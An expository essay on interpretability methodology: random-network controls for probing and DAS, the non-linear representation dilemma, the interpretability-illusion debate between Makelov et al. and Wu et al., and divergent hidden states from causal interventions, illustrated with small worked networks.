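The salmon in that title comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. They found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the methods made very many comparisons without correcting for them. The paper uses "dead-salmon result" to mean an explanation that a full analysis returns for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. It cites cases from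 most branches of interpretability, including causal methods with non-linear maps.

Its remedy is a statistical test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on several networks with the same architecture and random weights, then calculates

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 5% threshold. With 100 networks, it is about 0.01.

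The paper tries the test on three probing tasks. In the first, linear probes read the sentiment of film-review sentences from BERT's hidden states. They beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test did not distinguish the trained model from 100 randomly initialised copies at any layer. In the second, on parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The researchers explain that much of the information about parts of speech is already present in the initial word vectors, and random layers don't destroy it. In the third, the probe had to recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small Pythia model. For this task the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word vectors, and the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. Comparing the probe with guessing would have attributed all the information already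 in the word vectors to the model's layers.

None of these experiments uses DAS, but the test would apply to it with IIA as the score. Sheng's results include only two fully random BERTs for the 256-dimensional subspace, so the formula gives 1/3, however large the gap. That understates the evidence, since scores of 0.34 and 0.39 make a chance score of 0.95 hard to believe. Still, testing 20 random networks wouldn't take long. Geiger and colleagues reported about 1,100 seconds for a search on this task, so 20 searches would take roughly six hours.

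Researchers should also give the search as many attempts on each random network as on the trained one. Otherwise the comparison partly measures the number of attempts. If they report the best of three random starts for the trained network, they should do the same for every random network. For Alpaca, a fair test would repeat the search over seven layers and many token positions in each random copy, which takes much more compute with seven billion parameters.

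*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artefacts "a low bar" and suggests other comparisons, including networks with one block of random weights, partly trained networks, and randomly rotated hidden states. A network with trained word vectors and random layers shows how much of a result the words alone could produce, and an early training checkpoint shows whether the result depends on something the model learned late.

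### What the controls leave open about a site

A low score on every control would show that DAS needs a trained network and a sensible task, but not that the network uses the learned subspace at the layer and position where the search found it.

Suppose that DAS finds a direction at each of two words in a sentence. Both directions have an effect of 6 on the real task, 2 on the control task and 1 in an untrained copy of the network, so the controls give no way to tell them apart. But copying the whole hidden state from the source input moves the output by 5 at the first word and by 0 at the second. The full difference between the two hidden states therefore changes the output by itself only at the first word. The direction learned at the second word has an effect that copying the whole hidden state there doesn't have.

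Tanyel and Ayvaz criticize both control tasks and untrained networks for adjusting for a whole task or a whole network. That is slightly unfair to CausalGym, since Arora and colleagues subtract the control effect at each layer and position before averaging. But the subtraction compares one trained direction with another trained at the same site. If the model carries grammatical number to that position without using it there, DAS may find it easier to turn number into a preference for "are" than into a preference for "give", and the site will then still have positive selectivity.

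## How flexible may the learned map be?

The DAS searches in these tests used rotations, but a researcher can make the same kind of swap with any change of coordinates φ that has an inverse, called an alignment map:

*h*′ = φ⁻¹(the first *k* coordinates of φ(*h*_s), the remaining coordinates of φ(*h*_b))

If φ is a rotation, this is DAS. A more flexible φ might find variables that the network stores in a curved or folded form, which no rotation can isolate. But it might also perform more of the computation itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost every hypothesis can pass if φ can be any invertible map.

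### The theorem

Let *A*(*b*, *s*) be the high-level model's output on base input *b* when one of its variables takes its value from source input *s*. Let *N*_φ(*b*, *s*) be the network's output after the corresponding swap through φ. For every high-level model *A* and network *N* that meet five assumptions, the theorem states that

there is a φ such that *N*_φ(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*) for all *b* and *s*

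In other words, some map gives an IIA of 100% on every possible pair of inputs, however the network actually reaches its answers. The full theorem also covers swaps of several variables in several layers. It assumes the following:

1. One could number the possible inputs, as one can with texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different hidden states, so no layer loses information about the input.
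3. At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each high-level variable its own coordinate, in the right order, and still have a coordinate left over in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two that produced the same hidden state. The third assumption can fail, because some language models have tokens that they can never rank first, but this seems uncommon.

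### A look-up table for a staircase lamp

A small invented network shows how the proof works. Two switches control a lamp, which is on if exactly one of them is up. The network receives the positions of the switches and outputs "on" or "off". At one layer, its hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is a label from 1 to 4, one for each combination of switch positions, and later layers don't use it. The second is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off, and later layers output "on" if it is at least 0.5.

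| Input | Left switch | Right switch | Hidden state | Code under φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | down | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | down | up | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 3 | up | down | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| 4 | up | up | (4, 0) | (4, 4) |

By this layer the network has finished the task, and nothing it does afterwards depends on the left switch separately. Suppose a researcher proposes that the layer stores the left switch's position for later layers to combine with the right one. With input 2 as the base and input 3 as the source, the swap should then give left up and right up, so the lamp should go off. No rotation can produce this result, because swapping along a single direction lowers the second number by at most 0.5, which leaves the answer at "on", and swapping the whole state gives input 3's answer, which is also "on".

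The map in the last column can reach an IIA of 100%. Each of its coordinates records which input the network received. Copying the first coordinate from input 3 to input 2 gives the code (3, 2). No real input has this code, so the researcher can choose which hidden state it translates back to. They choose (32, 0), and the later layers use the 0, so the network's answer is "off". There are twelve mixed codes like this, and the researcher can give each one the answer that the hypothesis requires. With different answers in the table, the same method would seem to show that the layer stores the right switch's position.

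The general proof does this layer by layer. Each coordinate of φ identifies the entire hidden state, so after a swap one coordinate identifies the source and another identifies the base. Together they determine the answer the high-level model would give. Because small changes to a hidden state usually don't change the answer, infinitely many hidden states produce that answer, and φ⁻¹ can always output one that no real input produces.

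This relies on infinitely precise numbers. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so one coordinate in a real computer couldn't identify each of a million prompts, though several coordinates together could. Even so, a perfect score needn't show where the network keeps a variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same point about causal abstraction in general. Agreement between two models under all corresponding interventions doesn't necessarily determine where the lower-level model represents each high-level variable.

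### Putnam's rock

Philosophers of mind had a similar argument decades earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite computation of a certain simple kind. The rock passes through a series of different physical states, and if any labelling is allowed, someone can label the first as the computation's first state, the next as its second, and so on, whichever computation they choose.

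David Chalmers replied that, to implement a computation, the rock must also be such that it would have followed the computation's rules if it had started in a different state. Putnam's labels don't ensure this. Chalmers also held that when a computation's state has several components, each should correspond to a separate part of the object.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this debate to neural networks. Interchange interventions test Chalmers' requirement about what would have happened otherwise, but the look-up map meets it because the map determines where each swap leads. The look-up map fails the requirement of separate parts, since both of its coordinates depend on the entire hidden state. But each coordinate of a typical rotation also depends on the entire hidden state, so a strict reading of that requirement would rule out DAS as well. We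 need a limit on the permitted maps that is looser than requiring one neuron for each variable and tighter than allowing any invertible map.

### Training flexible maps

The theorem only says that a suitable map exists, and gradient descent might never find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map:

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and the search only chooses which ones to swap.
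- The linear map is the usual DAS rotation.
- The non-linear map is a RevNet, a neural network whose layers have exact inverses. Adding layers or widening them makes it more flexible.

They began with Geiger and colleagues' hierarchical equality task, where rotations again did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. With a ten-layer RevNet, the IIA was nearly perfect at all three layers for the two hypotheses about equality. Someone using rotations would conclude that the separate equalities are hard to find by the third layer, but would see no such change with the RevNet.

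They then tried networks with random weights. The most flexible map reached an IIA above 80% on new test pairs, whereas rotations had stayed near 50% in Geiger and colleagues' narrow untrained networks. The 80% figure comes from the best of five runs, with eight coordinates for each of the two variables, which together fill the layer. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network can't do the task and so breaks the fifth assumption.

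The results were more extreme for language models, which were tested on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The high-level model has one variable, for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and swapping its value should switch the answer from one name to the other. Of the four Pythia models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but RevNets reached 100% in randomly initialised models of all four sizes. They did less well in the trained versions of the two smaller models, perhaps because training had made the hidden states harder to tell apart.

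During one of these searches, in an untrained model with 31 million parameters, the loss stayed almost flat for about 2,000 steps and then fell suddenly. A network's loss sometimes follows this pattern when the network abruptly learns a task, and the RevNet was the only network being trained.

Rotations looked better in this experiment. In the largest model, their IIA rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did. But it was sometimes higher than that accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that even a linear map may partly learn the task. Sheng saw something similar after randomising BERT's output classifier. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a swap can push the model harder towards an answer than an ordinary input does, and so succeed where the model narrowly fails. Under either explanation, a swap that exceeds the model's accuracy is doing something the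 network doesn't reliably do by itself.

### The dilemma

Restricting the search to rotations makes the test harder to pass, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly. If it doesn't, the search may miss a variable that the network uses. Dropping the restriction removes this assumption, but a pass is then weak evidence, because the map rather than the network may have supplied the variable. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

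The map's flexibility also affects how we should read comparisons between methods. The only team to enter the variable-locating part of the BlackboxNLP competition improved its scores with non-linear maps. We would expect this improvement whether or not the models store some variables non-linearly.

One intermediate choice is an invertible linear map, which *Parasite Features* (2026) mentions. Such a map may stretch the space and use directions that aren't perpendicular. It determines both the subspace to replace and, separately, what to leave unchanged, so swapping *k* dimensions of a *d*-dimensional hidden state involves 2*k*(*d* − *k*) adjustable parameters, twice as many as with a rotation. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about the linear maps they fit between brain recordings and computer models, which some consider too permissive and others too restrictive.

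### Does the map work on new examples?

One reply is that a look-up table only works for the inputs it lists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Testing on new examples exposes some bad maps. When they used different names for training and testing, the RevNet no longer succeeded in the untrained language model with 410 million parameters. In the trained model, it still scored 100%, and a rotation did reasonably well.

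But a flexible map can also learn a general rule. In the equality task, the objects are lists of numbers drawn from a continuous range, so practically every object in the test set is new. The RevNet still scored above 80% in random networks, so it can't have been relying on memorized objects and had presumably learned to do some of the comparing.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer because they had trained it into the networks. Let P, Q and R stand for whether the first, second and third pairs of objects match. Each network had to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)". They trained one network to store the two parts of the first formula in its second layer, and another to store the two parts of the second. When the learned map was a rotation, the right formula scored about 100% in each network, while the wrong one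 scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. When the map was a RevNet, the wrong formula did about as well as the right one on test pairs that the search had not used.

This is strong evidence against relying on generalisation alone, but weaker evidence that rotations generally identify the right formula. The model was deliberately trained to keep each variable in its own group of neurons, where a linear map could find it.

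### Charging for complexity

Another reply is to accept flexible maps but count their complexity against them. This should penalise look-up tables heavily. The table for the lamp network, which has four inputs, needs twelve entries, and a table for a network with 1,000 inputs would need 999,000. The number of parameters in a rotation doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

The language-model results suggest that how complex a map must be to succeed is more informative than whether some map succeeds. An eight-layer RevNet scored nearly 100% in the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, so its score was no guide to what the model had learned. One- and two-layer RevNets reached 100% only as training went on.

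If a rotation scores 85% and a two-layer RevNet scores 97%, nobody has a principled way to decide whether the extra twelve points justify the extra layers. Researchers who used probes faced the same choice between accuracy and complexity. They proposed control tasks, plots of accuracy against complexity, and measures of how briefly one could describe the labels with the probe's help, but did not settle on one solution. Comparing trained and untrained networks with the same kind of map avoids the need to weigh accuracy against complexity, and the eight-layer map fails this comparison on name completion.

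### Do later layers favour linear maps?

The best argument for rotations is that later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so they read it along particular directions. If a network has computed a variable that later layers will use, storing it along a few directions makes it easy for them to read.

This also explains why a linear map's failure can be the correct result. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the next layer computes *x* − *y* and *y* − *x*, sets whichever is negative to zero, and adds them to get the distance between *x* and *y*. The earlier layer contains enough information to determine whether *x* equals *y*, but the network hasn't compared them yet. A rotation can't isolate their equality there, while a RevNet could compute it and make it look as if the layer already represented it. The rotation is therefore the better choice if we want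 to know when the network makes the comparison.

Although storing variables linearly is convenient, networks don't always have to do so, because later layers can combine several weighted sums non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols, for example, develop non-linear "onion" representations, which distinguish positions in the sequence by the size of a vector instead of its direction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in August 2025 that there was no known example of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but this doesn't count as an example because a circle lies in a plane, which a rotation can isolate.

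A variable may also look non-linear because researchers have described it the wrong way. Researchers first thought that a model trained on the board game Othello stored the state of the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found a linear representation by describing each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. When a linear search fails, it might therefore be better to revise the hypothesis before trying a more flexible map.

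Linearity is a reasonable default for language models, then, but it only limits how much computation the map can do. It doesn't guarantee that the network uses the direction the map finds, and *Parasite Features* reports that even rotations can fit spurious features.

### Many explanations at once

A simple map doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will pass, either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search every candidate, without rotation or gradient descent. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the same rule as the staircase lamp. They tried to match groups of its neurons to the intermediate steps of two different formulas for XOR. Both formulas passed with an IIA of 100%, and together they had 159 perfect mappings, not counting those that only narrowed another mapping.

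They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task without the rest. They found 85 perfect circuits. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations of their neurons as logic gates, for a total of more than 45,000.

Among networks with at least one perfect mapping, the median number rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

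These totals probably overstate the problem for larger models. A network with two binary inputs has only four basic cases and a single yes-or-no output, so little can distinguish one formula from another. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. They also count the same formula in two places as two incompatible explanations, although a network could contain two working copies. But size by itself doesn't remove the problem, since a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

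Méloux and colleagues consider whether we need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions, and someone who only wants to predict or control a network might likewise accept more than one explanation. The comparison is less reassuring for claims about mechanisms, because two mappings that put the same variable in different neurons may give the same predictions for every swap made so far but different predictions when a researcher swaps one group of neurons and holds the other fixed.

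## Can a subspace pass through a route the network does not use?

Restricting the search to rotations limits how much computation the map can do, but a swap along a single direction can still succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap along a learned direction can use information from a part of the hidden state that later layers ignore to change another part that normally stays constant. The output then changes as the hypothesis predicts, even though the information normally takes another route.

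Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Several developers of DAS replied that "illusion" is the wrong word, and that the experiments had discovered something about how networks store information.

### Two directions that do nothing alone

The effect needs two kinds of direction. A causally disconnected direction is one whose value never affects the output. A dormant direction has a value that hardly varies across real inputs, so swapping that value between two inputs changes almost nothing, but setting it to an unusual value would change the output.

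Take a disconnected direction *d* whose value differs between the base and the source, and a dormant direction *m* at right angles to it. A swap along *d* does nothing because no later layer uses it. A swap along *m* does nothing because the base and the source have the same value there. But suppose the search settles on the direction halfway between them:

*u* = (*d* + *m*) / √2

The swap adds (*u*·*s* − *u*·*b*) *u* to the base hidden state. Since *m*·*s* and *m*·*b* are equal, the difference along *u* comes entirely from *d*. If we write *D* for *d*·*s* − *d*·*b*, the new hidden state is

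*b* + (*D*/2) *d* + (*D*/2) *m*

The change along *d* doesn't affect later layers, but the change along *m* does, and it gives the activation along *m* a value that real inputs don't produce. In effect, the swap has measured a difference along *d* and copied half of it to *m*. If *u* made an angle α with *d*, the amount copied would be *D* sin α cos α. This is largest at 45 degrees, so a search that rewards large effects should mix the two directions about equally.

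Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It multiplies the input *x* by the weights (1, 0, 1), which gives the hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*), and then takes a weighted sum with the weights (0, 2, 1), which gives *x* again. The first hidden number is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, since it is always zero but has an output weight of 2. The third carries the signal. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the possible swaps give these results:

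| Swapped | New hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second numbers | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Value along the diagonal of the first and second numbers | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Whole hidden state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal is the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The base has the value 0.71 along it and the source has 3.54, so the swap adds 2.83 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0), to the base state. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third number still has its base value. For any base input *x* and source input *x*′, the patched state is ((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*), and the output is *x*′. The diagonal therefore has an IIA of 100% on every pair of inputs.

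### An idle layer in GPT-2 Small

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Each layer includes an MLP, which processes each token position separately. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP expands 768 numbers into 3,072, applies a non-linear function to each, and multiplies the results by an output matrix *W* to produce 768 numbers again. Those 768 numbers can depend on at most 768 independent directions in the 3,072-dimensional space, so at least 2,304 dimensions are causally disconnected, meaning that changes along them do not affect the MLP's output.

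Makelov and colleagues used the name-completion task, in which the right answer is the name that appears only once in the sentence. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to find the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but didn't seem to contribute much.

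Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction inside this MLP, at the last token, that carried the position of the repeated name. They used several hundred training pairs and tested the direction on a new sentence template with new names, objects and places. Their main measure was the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. The gap is normally about 3.5, so the model gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the repeated one. A swap that closes 100% of the gap leaves the two names equally likely on average.

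| Swapped inside the MLP | Share of the gap closed | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 numbers | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |

Swapping the learned direction closed nearly half the gap, reducing the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Swapping everything in the MLP, including that direction, made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction left less than a third of the learned effect, even though that part has no effect by itself.

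The direction also had roughly the composition that the derivation predicts, with a disconnected part of length 0.65 and a remainder of length 0.75. Values differed clearly between the two name orders along the disconnected part, but much less along the remainder. The MLP's output along the direction that the later heads read normally varied only slightly with the name order. After the swap, this variation was strong and reversed.

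Using more directions didn't solve the problem. A learned subspace of 100 dimensions closed 62% of the gap, with an IIA of 13%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its directions into a disconnected part and a remainder, and swapped the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by all the parts. This larger subspace contains the original one, but swapping it closed only 17% of the gap, with an IIA of 2%. Similarly, in the copying network, swapping both of the first two numbers has less effect than swapping along their diagonal. The larger swap also sets the dormant direction to the value it has on a real input, which cancels the push.

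They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. To avoid disrupting the model, they kept the real MLP's output and added only the change that a swap made in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with a larger effect than before. The rest of the model kept its trained weights, so this experiment resembles Sheng's partly randomised BERT, in which the search also got a useful signal through untrained layers.

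Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden activations will usually reflect the difference between the inputs, and its output matrix can write almost anything to the residual stream, including the signal that the later component reads. Both are true regardless of what the MLP does in the task.

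### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Their other case concerns factual recall. They chose 40 pairs of facts that GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, recalls correctly. For each pair, they trained one direction inside an MLP so that swapping along it would make the model give the other fact's answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The swaps often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole MLP.

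This case has a close connection with ROME, a method for editing facts permanently. ROME changes the MLP's output matrix from *W* to *W* + *pq*ᵀ, where *p* and *q* are two vectors. Such a change is called a rank-one edit. For a hidden state *h* inside the MLP, it adds (*q*·*h*) *p* to the output. A swap along *u* adds (*u*·*s* − *u*·*b*) *Wu*. The edit and the swap therefore have identical effects on the base input at that token if

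*p* = (*u*·*s* − *u*·*b*) *Wu* and *q*·*b* = 1

So every such swap has a matching edit. Because the edit is permanent, it also affects every other token, but in their tests this made a negligible difference to the model's predictions.

They also found an approximate converse. For a given ROME edit, they looked for a vector *u*, of any length, such that subtracting (*u*·*h*) *u* from the hidden state would have much the same effect. In layers 20 to 35, the two interventions were very similar. The success of the subspace version depended almost entirely on the disconnected part of *u*. Without that part, the subspace version scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

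Earlier in 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit a fact successfully in layers that don't seem to store it. The equivalence offers an explanation, since an edit can activate a dormant route in a layer that normally has nothing to do with the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't consider this a fault in ROME, which is supposed to change the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

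These 2023 results are from GPT-2 models, which are small and old by current standards. More recent evidence, such as Tanyel and Ayvaz's results on name completion, suggests that inflated effects also occur in other models.

### Does the diagonal pass Craver's test?

In the copying network, the diagonal passes both halves of the mutual manipulability test. Changing the input from 1 to 5 raises the value along the diagonal from 0.71 to 3.54, and changing that value changes the output.

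Craver and colleagues made the test stricter by requiring matched experiments, but the diagonal passes these too:

- Inhibiting the part: if the input is 5 and we set the value along the diagonal to zero, the hidden state becomes (2.5, −2.5, 5) and the output falls to 0.
- Exciting the part: if the input is 0 and we set the value to 3.54, the hidden state becomes (2.5, 2.5, 0) and the output is 5.
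- Engaging the whole: if the input is 5, the value is 3.54 and the output is 5.

The excitatory experiment uses exactly the value that a real input produces. The background also stays the same between experiments, so this isn't a version of Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample.

Every real hidden state in this network has the form (*x*, 0, *x*). Neither (3, 2, 1) nor (1, 0, 5), the state we get by swapping the third number, has that form. If we said the experiments were still unmatched because the hidden state as a whole is abnormal, we would have to exclude the direction that seems right along with the one that seems wrong.

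Causal betweenness looks more promising. The input affects the first and third numbers, and of those two, only the third affects the output. The input doesn't affect the output through the first two numbers, so it can't do so through a mixture of them. Baumgartner and Casini's proposed check gives the same result. If we hold the third number at 1 and change the input from 1 to 5, the hidden state is (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

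Both arguments assume that the three numbers are the network's parts. Makelov and colleagues concede in an appendix that another choice of axes reverses the verdict. These three directions are perpendicular to each other and describe the same hidden state:

| Axis | Value on input *x* | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the diagonal | 0.71*x* | 1.41 | Carries the signal |
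| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22*x* | 0 | Disconnected |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

With these axes, the diagonal carries the input to the output. The original third number is now a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one, which was the objection to the diagonal. The network's outputs are the same under either description, so we can't use betweenness to decide which direction is the real part without another reason to prefer one set of axes.

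### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this approach also classifies good explanations as illusions. They formalise it as a test that removes a direction's disconnected part, repeats the swap with what remains, and classifies the direction as illusory if most of the effect has gone.

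They apply this to the third number in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues had treated as the right answer. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8) and (0, 0.4, 0.2). The first part is disconnected because the output weights (0, 2, 1) give it a total of zero. Swapping along only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, whereas swapping along the full direction raises it to 5. The direction therefore loses 80% of its effect and counts as an illusion.

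Wu and colleagues expect this to happen often. Real inputs produce hidden states in only a limited region, which in the copying network is the line through (1, 0, 1). A useful direction must follow the variation within that region, and some of that variation may lie along directions that later layers ignore. They agree with Makelov and colleagues that many MLPs will contain directions like the one in GPT-2 Small, but regard this as an ordinary result of the geometry of hidden states.

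They also see the diagonal as a second correct explanation of the copying network. If we rotate only the first two numbers, the diagonal contributes *x* to the output, the perpendicular direction contributes −*x*, and the third number contributes *x*, so the network computes *x* − *x* + *x*. Swapping in the source's value for either positive term gives the source's answer. The network can therefore be said to copy its input in two ways.

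The 80% loss depends on a detail of the calculation, however. The remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45, and the swap formula uses the direction twice, once to measure the difference and once to add it. The shortfall in length therefore reduces the effect to 0.45², or 20%. If we first stretch the remainder to length one, as Wu and colleagues say Makelov's code does, the swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, with no loss at all. (They claim in a footnote that stretching makes the apparent illusion worse, but carrying out the swap shows the opposite.)

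This doesn't fix the test in the copying network, because the diagonal does just as well. It keeps 40% of its effect without stretching, more than the third number keeps, and all of it with stretching. With a single output, there is only one connected direction, so every remainder lies along it. The test can be more informative in GPT-2 Small, whose MLP has up to 768 connected directions. There, the learned direction lost most of its effect even with the stretched remainder.

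Wu and colleagues object more strongly to the experiments. They see an IIA of 4.2%, in a model that gets 91.6% of the completions right, as a failure to find anything. They also distrust the share of the gap closed as a measure. If a model gives one name a probability of 50.5% and a swap lowers it to 50.25%, the swap has closed about half the gap with no real effect.

GPT-2 Small is usually far more confident than that, so closing half of its gap is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues also point out that four heads write the position signal and three others do most of the reading, so a single component could matter without changing the answer on its own. But the objection still limits what the result shows about DAS. Anyone using IIA in the usual way would have rejected this direction, so it isn't an example of a spurious subspace that passes the test.

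The directions for facts do have high success rates, but Makelov and colleagues trained each one on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably say they wouldn't endorse this design, because it lets the search overfit and tests only whether the model returns the source's answer, which some direction could achieve almost anywhere in the network. Together, the two cases show that the dormant route exists in real models and that DAS can find it, but neither includes a direction with a high IIA on unseen examples.

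Another of their objections seems weaker. They warn that plots of how inputs are distributed along the two parts of a direction can't support causal claims, because a direction can separate two groups of inputs without having any causal role. This is true, but Makelov and colleagues also have swap results, and the output matrix guarantees that the disconnected part has no effect of its own.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 Small, they got an IIA of 4% inside the MLP, nearly the same as before. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the name. Both groups therefore agree that GPT-2 Small doesn't rely on this MLP to pass on the name's position, but they disagree about what to call a direction in the MLP that can still change the answer.

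### What the boundary of the layer adds

The copying network is a much better model of GPT-2 Small if we treat its first two numbers as activations inside an MLP and the third as the residual stream that bypasses it. Swapping all the MLP activations then gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Swapping only along the diagonal raises the output to 5, even though the MLP contributes nothing to the output on any real input. Removing the diagonal's disconnected part leaves only the second number, and swapping that has no effect, so the test now gives the result that Makelov and colleagues intended.

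Rotating the axes inside the MLP can't change this, because swapping the whole MLP gives the same result with any axes. To make the diagonal look like the natural route, we would need axes that mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues reject such axes because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, and mixing them would make explanations less simple. Williams and colleagues' doubts about whether components are the right units apply here too, but the architecture at least fixes the boundary between components before anyone searches for a subspace.

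One could also defend the diagonal by arguing that the MLP really does contain two signals that cancel each other, the *x* and −*x* of the rotated description, and that the swap changes only one of them. Causal betweenness doesn't rule this out. Craver and colleagues say that the process between a mechanism's input and output may be less like a chain than a rope of tightly entwined fibres, and two of those fibres could have opposite effects.

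Makelov and colleagues can't disprove this, but they think it unlikely. Strong signals that cancel almost exactly are probably rare, and researchers usually find that only a few components are involved in a given task. Their experiment with random weights is the best evidence. If a pair of cancelling signals were enough to make an MLP part of the mechanism, a random MLP in the same place would also be part of it, and so would almost any MLP between two communicating components. Calling an MLP part of the mechanism would then describe little more than its location.

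So the copying network doesn't show that one direction in a hidden state is real and another illusory. The GPT-2 Small result doesn't depend on that claim, because it shows that a subspace can have an effect that the component containing it doesn't. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in places all the information must pass through, especially the residual stream, where they found a direction they accept as genuine for the same task.

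### Hidden states that no input produces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* treats the dormant route as one case of a broader problem. Most interventions can produce divergent hidden states, which the network never reaches on real inputs. For example, suppose the natural states fill a disc. Combining the horizontal position of its rightmost point with the vertical position of its highest point gives a point outside the disc, at 1.41 times the radius from the centre. The only convex regions that avoid this are boxes aligned with the axes.

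The researchers also measured divergence in language models under three interventions: Boundless DAS, adding the average difference between two groups of hidden states, and replacing hidden states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was.

Divergence is harmless if it does not affect the computation that the claim is about. Swapping the third number in the copying network gives (1, 0, 5), which differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in the first number, and that number does not affect the output. Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour only in contexts nobody tested.

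One example of a hidden pathway uses a small network with three units, each of which is on only when its weighted sum is positive. The network answers "A" if any unit is on. Real A inputs turn on unit 1 or unit 2, but never unit 3. Adding the average difference between A and B states to one of the B states turns on only unit 3, and the network answers "A". A researcher who looked only at the answers would think the intervention worked through the same units as a real A input.

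The researchers then extend this network with a number that represents the context. The same intervention produces "A" when the context number is below 0.75, but "C" when it is between 0.75 and 1, even though contexts in that range don't normally lead to "C". Tests that only use context numbers below 0.75 would miss the change to "C".

Another of their examples resembles the cancelling signals in the MLP. A network multiplies four hidden numbers by the weights (1, −1, 0.5, 0.5), and its output depends on the sign of the total. The first two numbers are equal on every real input, so they always cancel, and only the other two affect the output. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1), with a total of 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), with a total of −1. Copying only the second number from the source into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1), with a total of −1. This matches the source's total, even though the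 swap left the two numbers that normally determine the output unchanged. The researchers consider such balanced numbers unlikely in practical models, but say they could arise if the inputs to a layer vary in only a few dimensions.

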